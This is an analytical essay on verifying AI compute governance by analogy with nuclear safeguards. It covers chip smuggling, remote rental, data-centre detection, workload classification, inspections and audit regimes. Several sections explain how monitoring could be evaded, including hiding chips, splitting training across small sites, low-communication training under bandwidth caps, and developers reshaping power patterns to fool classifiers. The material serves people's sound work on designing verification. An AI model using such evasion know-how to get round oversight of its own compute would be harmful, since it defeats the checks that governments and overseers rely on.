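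The manufacturer's compliance staff grew suspicious as the orders increased, held up shipments and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the defendants allegedly responded by arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, so that the customer would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. They also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers. Before an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, a surveillance camera recorded the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas. Supermicro says the defendants deceived it too.

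On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth person to the case, Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen they describe as a fugitive. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly used his companies to hide orders placed for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore firm. Prosecutors say that some of Megaspeed's customers have ties to the Chinese military, and that one of Shao's companies develops components for missile and radar systems. If proven, these claims will be better evidence of the chips' purpose than the smuggling is, because they concern who wanted the chips.

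Other cases follow a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Prosecutors have charged three people with trying to send chips to China through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology company's owner in California.

In most of these cases the accused are middlemen. The US attorney who brought the Supermicro case said the defendants acted to drive sales, but the sellers' motive doesn't show what the buyers wanted. A Chinese developer might not know it was using smuggled chips if it rented them from a cloud company that had bought them through a broker. Finding smuggled chips in a commercial cloud therefore tells an observer something about the cloud's owner, but the observer would need the owner's customer records to learn anything about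 the developer.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The lower figure is close to what indictments and investigative reporting document. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China and more than half of what Anthropic was using at the time, although it is presumably spread across many buyers.

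Trade statistics offer a partial check on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap. Ordinary differences in how the two customs services record goods could also explain it, though it would be surprising for them to produce a gap this large. Nuclear inspectors make a similar comparison when they check one state's reported uranium exports against another's reported imports.

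These volumes matter even if they are not evidence of intent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI compute, but it excludes smuggled chips. Comparing a Chinese developer's known capacity with its customers' needs could therefore miss much of its capacity. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 3,200 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in 90 days, and the median estimate of smuggled compute is equivalent to about 200 times that many H100s.

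### Renting restricted chips abroad

A Chinese company can avoid smuggling by renting chips in another country and using them over the internet. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents this way. The range is wide mainly because cloud companies do not publish the figure. Even the low end is about as large as the median estimate for smuggled chips.

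On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, brought this kind of rental under its rules. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the sender knows that the site will supply a significant volume of computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Sellers and data centres have to investigate who owns their customers. A data centre that was already supplying such companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

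Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and so scores about 16,000, which makes the threshold around 750 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore applies well before a customer has enough compute for a major training run.

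The limit covers a single data centre or a group of linked ones. A company could perhaps stay under it by renting a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected clouds. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips could not exchange results quickly enough, but it would work for running finished models or small experiments.

### When the rule changes and the purchase does not

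The November rule also requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States and the seller meets reporting requirements. If a Malaysian company orders a thousand chips for its customers on 18 November and another thousand for the same purpose on 20 November, it needs a licence only for the second order. An American-owned competitor in Malaysia may not need a licence for either order.

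Export rules have also loosened. Prosecutors say the chips smuggled in the Supermicro case included Nvidia's H200. In January 2026 the bureau adopted its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which a Chinese company could legally obtain that chip with a licence, though it might have had to smuggle it a year earlier.

Even experts sometimes disagree about whether a past transaction was lawful. In the new rule, the bureau makes claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers remotely, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". A company might have relied on competent legal advice and still appear on an observer's list of violators.

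The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next. Whether a use is legal therefore depends on what the chips are running, which is hard to see from outside. A Chinese company could rent thousands of chips to recommend videos and later use some of them to train a language model. The change would need a licence, but it would involve no new shipment that customs officers could notice.

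China restricts exports of some AI technology too. In August 2020 it added algorithms that recommend content to individual users to its list of technologies that require an export licence. If it extended the list to cover installing certain models overseas, but not using them through a website, a foreign company could break Chinese law by running a listed model on its own servers, while a competitor using the same model through the website would not.

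The NPT and the suppliers' common rules gave Carlson a fairly stable idea of what counted as illicit. An observer of AI would have to record which government's rule a buyer broke, when the rule took effect and what it was meant to prevent.

### Copying a model through its answers

Developers can also obtain model technology without any hardware. In distillation, a developer sends a more advanced model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Its model can acquire some of the same abilities with much less computation, though it does not reproduce the original's weights. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee in April that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all documented large campaigns of this kind. Anthropic attributed some to Chinese developers including DeepSeek. The campaigns ran through networks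 of accounts that hid who was behind them.

Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain the progress of Chinese developers, who have published real innovations. He suggests they have stayed close behind American companies by combining efficient methods, smuggled chips, overseas computing and distillation. Copying also plays a large role in Gan's model of a pause.

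Distillation usually breaks the provider's terms of use, and using false accounts to hide it looks suspicious. But a company that is short of compute has an obvious commercial reason to copy a competitor's product cheaply. Its accusers are also its competitors, and outsiders can't easily check their evidence.

The provider can read the customer's questions, which gives it evidence that a chip seller lacks. Millions of questions about programming and mathematics suggest that the customer wants a better general-purpose assistant. A systematic attempt to extract knowledge about making viruses more transmissible would be much more worrying, whether or not the customer used its real name. Those questions would be evidence under Carlson's sixth indicator, weapon work.

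### What evasion shows about a lab's purpose

Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, notes that leaders at the Chinese developers Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described their limited access to compute. He estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Chinese developers also have less money to spend. According to Chan, Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A company in this position would want more chips even if it made only ordinary commercial products, such as shopping assistants.

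Illicit procurement is probably much weaker evidence of a hidden dangerous project at an AI developer than of a nuclear weapons programme in a state. Suppose, as an invented example, that nine in ten developers with a hidden dangerous project would evade chip controls if they were shut out of the legal market, and that six in ten ordinary developers would too. Learning that a developer had evaded the controls would then multiply the odds of a hidden project by only 1.5. If nine in ten weapons programmes but only one in fifty civil nuclear programmes would buy on the black market, learning that a state had done so would multiply the odds of a weapons programme by 45. The real proportions are unknown.

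US officials care about evasion for a different reason. They want to keep advanced computing away from China's armed forces and intelligence services, and the bureau mentions weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage among the possible uses. A smuggled chip defeats that policy whatever its owner does with it, so officials can enforce the controls without judging whether a particular developer is hedging.

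Having no record of illicit procurement is even less informative when a developer can legally buy all it wants. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was more than two and a half times the median estimate for all chips smuggled into China, and the company didn't need a black market to build it. The developers with the most capacity to build a dangerous model are therefore among the least likely to show this sign, so its absence should give an observer almost no reassurance.

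### Hiding chips from a harmless register

Carlson's reasoning would apply again if honest owners had nothing to gain from evasion. This would be the case with a confidential register of who owns each advanced chip and where it is, if registration were free, did not limit purchases, and never led to a refusal of future sales. A company that merely wanted more compute would have no reason to keep its chips off the register. If a company hid several thousand anyway, and kept them hidden after someone had pointed out the omission, it would have to explain what it gained.

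No existing system meets these conditions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without something like banks' identity checks on their customers. But Chinese companies would see an American register as a tool for enforcing export controls, and anyone who registered smuggled chips would be confessing to a crime. A register would probably need a neutral operator and an amnesty for chips already in use. Even then, some owners might worry about revealing their plans to competitors or the location of their data centres to an enemy, as Iran may worry about revealing the location of its uranium.

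Registration would also require more than reading serial numbers, because a sticker can be removed with a hair dryer and put on another chip. An inspector could test a sample of the registered chips by running a calculation that a replica could not perform. This would confirm that the declared chips exist, but finding undeclared ones requires looking for the data centres that house them.

The size and persistence of a gap would matter more than its existence. Chips break, companies merge and clerks make mistakes, so a few dozen missing units are no cause for alarm. A missing cluster of 3,200 H100s would be more serious, because it could complete a training run of 10^25 operations within three months.

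Some illicit purchases could also be informative without a register if a legal route is open. If a Chinese company could get licensed H200s promptly and at a normal price, but still paid a smuggler extra for the same chip, a shortage would not explain its choice. The company might be avoiding the licence conditions, and an observer would want to know which one it could not accept.

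## Unusual data centres and unusual ways of running them

Carlson's fourth indicator concerns types of nuclear facility, and unusual ways of running them, that could help a state produce weapons. Chips missing from a register have to run somewhere, and the building that houses them may attract attention even if their purchase did not.

One of Carlson's examples of an unusual facility is a large research reactor fuelled with natural uranium. A modern civil programme has little use for one, so a state that builds it may want it for plutonium. Large hot cells, the shielded rooms where technicians handle highly radioactive material by remote control, are a related sign because a state could separate plutonium in them. His example of unusual operation is a power reactor whose operator keeps removing fuel ahead of schedule for "technical" reasons. The state then accumulates lightly used fuel, which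 contains the best plutonium for weapons.

Carlson asks whether anything about the programme is unusual compared with international practice. This test works for reactors because the practice is old and widely known. Most power reactors refuel every one to two years, so an early shutdown is noticeable, and an inspector can examine the fuel that is removed.

### What is normal for an AI data centre

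AI has no settled practice of this kind. A site drawing hundreds of megawatts would have been extraordinary a few years ago, but several companies now run one. An observer who judged by what was normal in 2023 would flag almost every large site built since then as suspicious.

Outsiders also know little about what developers normally do inside data centres. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator at METR recalls that every question to developers needed an obvious link to the risk of a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer did not intend. METR could not just ask developers to describe their training in detail. Without such descriptions, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether a particular way of training is unusual.

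Some departures from ordinary practice would still be noticeable. A data centre's size and power supply are the easiest to see, but large developers have commercial reasons to build even the biggest sites. A 200-megawatt site would be more surprising if its owner had no AI product, or if a ministry had ordered it without saying why.

Dense networking is the closest match to a hot cell. Training a large model requires fast links among all the chips in the run, whereas inference requires them mainly within the small group of chips that holds one copy of the model. If a company describes a site as purely for serving customers but pays to link tens of thousands of chips at full speed, it has bought more networking than that use requires. The company may only want the freedom to switch to training later, so the extra networking justifies little more than asking about it.

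The type of chip is less informative because most advanced chips can do both training and inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) mentions the possibility of chips that can only do inference. If such chips became the cheap standard for serving customers, a company that kept buying general-purpose chips for that work would need to explain why.

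Training campuses are ordinarily isolated from customers. Banks and government agencies also pay for isolated machines, and a developer worried about losing control of a model would isolate it too. A secret location is ambiguous for similar reasons, since many owners don't publish their addresses in order to protect the equipment. Hiding a site from local planners and the grid operator, or disguising it as another kind of building, goes well beyond that and would be the strongest of these signs.

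Long uninterrupted jobs are normal, because a large training run can last for weeks or months. A sudden change of use is closer to Carlson's unscheduled fuel discharge. Suppose a block of chips serves customers for a year, goes offline for three weeks for what the operator calls maintenance, draws full power throughout, then returns to service. The chips must have been running something, but unlike the reactor's fuel, they would hold no trace of it.

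### What satellites and power meters can detect

A large data centre is visible in satellite images long before it opens, because the builder has to clear land, connect the site to the grid and install rows of cooling equipment. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of a draft treaty on AI, estimates that governments could locate the large ones within days or weeks. An analyst can estimate a site's maximum power use from its cooling equipment, but the images do not show which chips are inside or what they are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count satellite images among the less robust supplements to their main methods.

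Power is a better guide to capacity. A site with 100,000 H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts. The chips use up to 70 megawatts of this, at 700 watts each, and the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling use the remainder. The table applies the same ratio to smaller sites and assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
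|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 3,200 | 4.2 MW | 90 days | 2.5 years |
| 32,000 | 42 MW | 9 days | 90 days |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 2.9 days | 29 days |

A 130-megawatt site is hard to miss. But a four-megawatt site could complete a run of 10^25 operations in three months, and it might not stand out at all, because plenty of ordinary factories use that much power. As algorithms improve, more of the dangerous training runs will fall in the upper rows of the table, where the sites are smaller.

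Even so, electricity use gives an observer of AI an advantage that nuclear inspectors lack. A run of 10^26 operations on H100s takes about 90 gigawatt-hours. Modern centrifuges use around 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, so the enrichment for one bomb takes about a quarter of a gigawatt-hour. A frontier AI project would use several hundred times as much, though newer chips are more efficient than the H100. Carlson worries that states can conceal centrifuge plants relatively easily, and the plants' modest demand for electricity is one reason they can.

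An observer who knows how efficient a site's chips are can also use its metered electricity to estimate the most computation it could have done. A utility's meter doesn't record power that a site generates itself, but the site still needs fuel deliveries or a river, and it still has to get rid of the heat.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for secret data centres. They think covert sites may be hard to detect, and that developers are getting better at running many sites as one. The supply chain for chips is much narrower. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts a single company's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90 per cent, so that company's records cover most of these chips.

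Those records show where a chip went first, but it may have moved since. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced restricted chips after the first sale using Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company ownership records. The likely routes into China included purchases by universities and a $4.6 billion importer. An investigator can do this without access to any data centre, but it takes time, and a training run may be finished before anyone finds the chips used for it.

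More directly, inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart say governments could begin this immediately if they had access.

They also describe a remote method, in which a chip answers signed messages from servers around the world and each server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a one-millisecond round trip must be within about 100 kilometres by fibre, or 150 kilometres even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light. A chip can seem further away by delaying its answer, but it can't seem closer. However, anyone who extracted the secret key with which the chip signs its replies could answer from another machine, so the method needs chips that resist tampering better than current ones do.

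### Telling training from inference

An observer can know that a building holds 32,000 chips without knowing what they are running. Workload classification is an attempt to infer the kind of job from external measurements, without reading its code or data.

During training, thousands of chips work in step. Each processes its share of the data, then all of them exchange corrections to the model's weights, and the cycle repeats, typically every few seconds. The cluster's power use tends to rise and fall with this cycle, and its internal network carries heavy, regular bursts of traffic. The job periodically saves its progress, which for a model with a trillion parameters can mean writing ten to twenty terabytes at once. Very little data has to leave the building. When a cluster serves customers instead, demand follows their waking hours, each copy of the model works separately, and a steady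 stream of small answers goes out to the internet.

Network traffic distinguishes training from inference most clearly. One full set of corrections for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, is a terabyte. That is about 250 million times the size of a 1,000-token answer, which is about four kilobytes.

Power readings are less reliable. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify jobs from power consumption if a well-resourced state were trying to deceive the observer. They think it could be feasible if inspectors also had temporary access to the code, since this would give them correctly labelled examples from the same site. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of predicting how efficiently a given job could run on a given cluster and how much power it should then draw. A classifier that is highly accurate on cooperative users'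 jobs could still misclassify those of a developer who knows the power patterns it relies on and changes them.

Even an accurate classifier would raise many false alarms in a commercial cloud. Suppose, as an invented example, that it recognises 95 per cent of training jobs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If ten of a region's 10,000 jobs are undeclared training runs, it will catch nine or ten of them and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real. The operator could greatly reduce the number of false alarms by first excluding every job too small to matter. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and few customers run jobs that large.

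Reinforcement learning causes a deeper problem because it combines inference with training. A developer has a model attempt a task many times (inference), scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely (training). When the attempts are long, most of the chips may spend most of their time on inference, and a small separate cluster, possibly in another building, may adjust the weights. Someone measuring the larger cluster would see what looks like a site running a finished model, even though its output is used to improve the next version.

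Internal inference looks even more like ordinary business. Agents that write code or design experiments for the developer produce the same traffic inside a cluster as agents that work for a customer. Their load may be steadier overnight, and fewer of their answers may leave the company's network, but a customer running automated jobs around the clock would look similar. If the concern is that a developer will automate its own research, even a perfect detector of training would miss much of that activity. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, checking only total training FLOP, or only the split between training and inference, would probably not be enough. That seems right, and heavier use of reinforcement learning makes the split less meaningful.

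### What the cloud operator can see

Cloud companies already have much of the missing information. They know who rented the chips, who pays for them, how many there are and how long the contract lasts. They also know which machines share a fast network, because a customer that wants 20,000 closely linked chips usually has to reserve them in advance. They record how busy the machines are and how much data they move in order to find faults and send bills. If one broken chip makes thousands of others stop and restart together from their last saved copy, they were probably training a single model.

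Satellite images show only the buildings that a region's customers share, and the electricity meter records only their combined use, so an outsider can't see how much each one uses. In a 300-megawatt region, one customer's 42-megawatt training run could be hard to distinguish from the rest of the load.

The operator also has a large sample of normal behaviour, which Carlson's test requires and which is otherwise missing for AI. It can compare a customer with thousands of others of a similar size, and with the same customer last year. If a company rents chips to serve a chatbot, but its traffic to the internet stops for three weeks while its traffic between chips rises a thousandfold, the operator can tell this is unusual without reading the customer's data.

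A cloud company has a limited view of its customers' work. Customers often bring their own software and encrypt their data, and some chips can encrypt what they hold in memory, so the company may know how a job uses the hardware but not what the job is for. It cannot tell from traffic whether a model is being trained on chemistry or customer service. It may not know who the real user is if its customer resells capacity, and if a developer rents from three clouds, each sees only part of the developer's work. A company like Google, which trains models in data centres it operates itself, has no independent operator that could report on its training. A cloud company may also be reluctant to report one of its largest customers.

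### Checking declared and undeclared work

Baker and colleagues divide verification into declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, inspectors have to confirm that the models and their outputs were produced as the owner claims and have the properties the rules require. To rule out undeclared uses, inspectors have to confirm that the reported work accounts for all the chips at known sites, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Carlson's fourth indicator is mostly useful for the checks on undeclared uses.

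They propose six fairly independent ways to check, and think that a full version of any one could verify compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. It will probably be possible to circumvent all three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but they work only if somebody who knows about the violation is willing to report it or lies about it unconvincingly.

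Inspectors could use power meters to compare declared use with measured use. Dean and Larsen's log of chip-hours could serve as the declaration. Because the company writes the log, inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs to see whether they produce the recorded results.

The sample can be small. If inspectors rerun a random fraction f of the computations, and n of the entries are false, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If they rerun one computation in a thousand, the chance is 63 per cent for 1,000 false entries and 95 per cent for 3,000. This works only if each entry covers a small computation, such as a single answer to a customer, because one enormous false entry would probably escape the sample. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reruns also need a computer that both sides trust not to leak the developer's secrets, which they call "a tall order".

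*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) deals with the risk that an operator replaces its records later. Devices on every data cable into and out of a site would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anybody alters the data. An auditor could later pick some of the codes and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checks. This is meant to make it infeasible to smuggle the results of hidden work out through those cables. It would be a strong safeguard against a secret model leaving the site, but a weaker one if the model does its research there.

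None of this equipment is in general use. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. David thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites.

### Changing the site so that it cannot train easily

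One of the facilities Carlson considers suspicious is the large research reactor that Iran had been building at Arak. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran was to redesign the reactor to minimise the risk of misuse, which left other governments with less need to guess what Iran intended to do with it.

Scher and Thiergart propose something similar for data centres. Inspectors would divide a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. Each group could still answer customers, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but the groups could not efficiently train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code, and existing technology would need only minor changes. Of the measures in their report, this seems the most practical for a site that claims to do only inference.

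If each group were limited to sending 10 megabytes a second, a terabyte of corrections would take about 28 hours to send, whereas ordinary training sends a set every few seconds. Such a limit suits some businesses better than others, because a service that produces video would need a looser one.

Developers are also learning to train with less communication. In distributed training, each group or site trains its own copy of the model and occasionally shares a compressed summary of what has changed. The 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B was trained as about 20 such copies, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. Compression made each update 146 times smaller than its 32-bit original. For a trillion-parameter model, the same compression would give an update of about 27 gigabytes, which would take 46 minutes to send at 10 megabytes a second. If 30 steps take five minutes, training would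 be about ten times slower instead of thousands of times slower.

That estimate probably favours the cheater, because it assumes that each group has enough memory for a full copy of the model and that the method works as well with hundreds of copies as with 20 (a site with 100,000 chips would have about 780 groups). But a tenfold delay is much less reassuring than a complete block, and methods of this kind are likely to improve.

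Distributed training also weakens every method that looks for large sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. By the ratio used above, each site would draw about 6.5 megawatts. If slow links caused no loss, seven sites could complete 10^26 operations in under 90 days; a tenfold loss would raise the number of sites needed to about 70. Companies acting openly prefer a few big sites because they are more efficient, but a state evading an agreement would accept the inefficiency, which is why Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres.

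### The audited sites in Plan A

Plan A is the most detailed proposal for putting these pieces together. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a scenario for delaying superintelligence until 2040, in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly although neither trusts the other. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by someone who contributed to the project's writing, says the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sites visible by satellite and manufacturers' customer records, and move nearly all of the existing chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each side would send auditors to the other's whitesites to install monitoring equipment and check it for tampering. Other auditors at the chip factories would check that new chips also go to whitesites.

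Under such a system, Carlson's test would be much easier to apply, because both governments would have agreed what a normal site looks like and any large group of chips outside a whitesite would be abnormal by definition. According to the essay, the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that the system would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

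The essay reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could hide 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute if it prepared competently for a year. It also gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project. The post's author replied that this figure does not yet allow for the chance of detection, and the post says that team members had different intuitions and remain quite uncertain.

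A small percentage can still be a large number of chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1.5 million H100-equivalents working as a single cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 46 hours. That number of chips is more than twice the median estimate for all those smuggled into China by the end of 2025. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to power, they would need about 1.6 gigawatts, as much as a very large nuclear reactor produces. A project of that size would have to use several sites or risk discovery.

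The plan's defenders accept that some compute may stay hidden but argue that it would not be enough for a covert project to advance quickly. According to the essay, a covert project with 1.5 per cent of the compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid series of improvements in which AI designs better AI. According to the post, algorithms spread to covert projects whereas compute does not, so Plan A lets legal projects add compute but tightly limits progress in algorithms. The commenter asked what would stop a covert project from rediscovering the algorithms everyone else had agreed not to use. The defenders' case therefore depends on the covert project making little algorithmic progress alone. Much recent progress in AI has come from algorithms, so the estimate of more than a decade looks like the least secure number in the plan.

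### Three facilities compared

The same observation can mean quite different things at a training campus, in a shared cloud region and at a hidden government site.

| | Dedicated training campus | Multi-tenant cloud region | Hidden state site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Show the site and roughly how large it is | Show the site but not its tenants | May show a building with a false purpose |
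| Electricity | One owner's load, high for weeks | Many customers' loads added together | Possibly no public meter |
| Supplier records | Large orders in the developer's or landlord's name | Orders in the cloud company's name | Indirect purchases or diverted chips |
| Sign that would matter most | Measured work that the log leaves out | A large tenant whose traffic changes without explanation | The concealment itself |
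| Best witness | The developer's staff and logs | The cloud operator | People who worked there |

The campus is the easiest of the three to find and, by Carlson's test, the least suspicious. Its purpose is to train large models, so long runs, dense networks and few outside customers are normal there. An observer would learn more by comparing the site's power use with its declared jobs than by studying its design.

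In the cloud region, a developer can switch from serving customers to training without building or buying anything, and only the operator is likely to notice, which makes this the worst case for an outside observer. It would be better than the campus if the operator were independent and had to report large unexplained changes, because two companies would then hold separate records of the same work.

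Carlson's reasoning applies best to hidden data centres. A government may have good reasons to keep a military data centre secret, so finding one would not prove that the government was building a dangerous model. But if it had agreed to declare its large sites, leaving one out would be as suspicious as hiding chips from a harmless register. Satellites and power meters may not reveal a hidden site, but it would still need builders, electricians and several dozen engineers who know how to train a frontier model. Those engineers are scarce enough that former colleagues might notice when they disappear from public work.

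## Refusing or obstructing inspectors

An inspector with the right to enter a data centre and question its staff could answer many questions that cannot be answered from satellite images and power readings. Carlson's fifth indicator covers states that make inspection difficult, either by breaking the rules they have accepted or by refusing to accept the strictest ones.

### What counts as a safeguards problem

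Carlson names serious violations, systematic violations and lack of cooperation with the IAEA. He does not define these terms, but they seem to require different evidence. A serious violation can be a single act, such as enriching uranium at a plant the state never declared. Systematic violations may each be minor, like a late or inaccurate report, but become worrying because they keep happening. A state can also be uncooperative without clearly breaking a rule, for example by disputing every request or sending documents that lack the information requested.

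One grade can lead to another. Iran's long failure to cooperate over undeclared material eventually led the IAEA's board to find it in non-compliance. Carlson counted six states with such a finding by 2015: Iraq, Iran, Libya, Syria, North Korea and Romania under its former regime. A finding matters because it allows the United Nations Security Council to act, whereas the Council has no established way to deal with a state that is merely unhelpful.

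Carlson emphasizes the additional protocol, the supplementary agreement that widens inspectors' access. According to Carlson, the agency has stressed that without the protocol it cannot give an assurance that a state has no undeclared activities. The main nuclear suppliers also consider whether a buyer has adopted the protocol before exporting sensitive technology. Carlson sees "no convincing reason" for a state with nothing to hide to refuse it.

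### Why refusing the protocol is informative

At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the agreement, but many of these have little nuclear activity to inspect. Few states with nuclear programmes were refusing the protocol in 2015. Carlson listed five in a footnote: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Syria and Venezuela. He noted separately that Algeria had not yet signed. Algeria signed in 2018, but the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that its protocol was still not in force at the end of 2024, 20 years after the agency's board approved it.

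Some governments object to the protocol on principle. Hiroshima for Peace, which follows nuclear diplomacy, reports that Brazil opposes turning a voluntary measure into the standard for safeguards. Another objection is that states without nuclear weapons should not have to accept new duties while the nuclear powers neglect their own duty to disarm. Russia wants every state to adopt the protocol but says that nobody should impose it. Hiroshima for Peace also quotes a 2023 resolution in which the IAEA's members call joining "the sovereign decision of any State".

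Carlson is probably too quick to dismiss these reasons. Of the five refusing states he lists, only Syria is also among his six cases of non-compliance, and Argentina and Brazil already inspect each other. Refusal still justifies a closer look, since other governments can fairly ask how the refusing state differs from its peers.

### What AI developers have to accept

No inspection agreement of this kind covers AI developers. As of December 2026, they operate under a mix of private arrangements, voluntary pledges and laws, and can refuse most requests without breaking any rule.

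Outside evaluators mostly depend on invitations from developers. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, and its *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. PulseAugur's *METR*, a machine-written summary, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable models for a pilot exercise in early 2026. Each developer can negotiate its own terms, so it is hard to compare one company's refusal of an evaluator with another's consent.

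The US government has relied on encouragement. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts proposed 90 days. In September a coalition asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing these models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs the full text to write its own rules. Outside observers need it too, because they cannot tell whether a company has met a standard that only the government and the companies have read.

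On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, a set of four commitments on internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the commitments "morally binding" but the government announced no way to enforce them.

Under a December White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the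 auditors to finish.

An observer will soon be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor. This is only modestly useful, because a company can hire an auditor and show it very little. The minimum standards are also internal, so two companies could both meet the January deadline with quite different controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring them.

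The European Union has the strongest powers. Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act let the European Commission demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act mostly applies to models placed on the European market and largely leaves out those still in research and development, where a hedging developer would want to keep a model.

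The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that providers can sign to show they comply with the Act. In July 2025 Meta announced it would not sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Most other leading American developers signed at least the safety chapter. Meta's refusal is the closest parallel in AI to refusing the additional protocol, and its argument resembles Brazil's. It is also about as weak a sign of a hidden purpose as Brazil's refusal, because Meta remains subject to the Act and objected in public.

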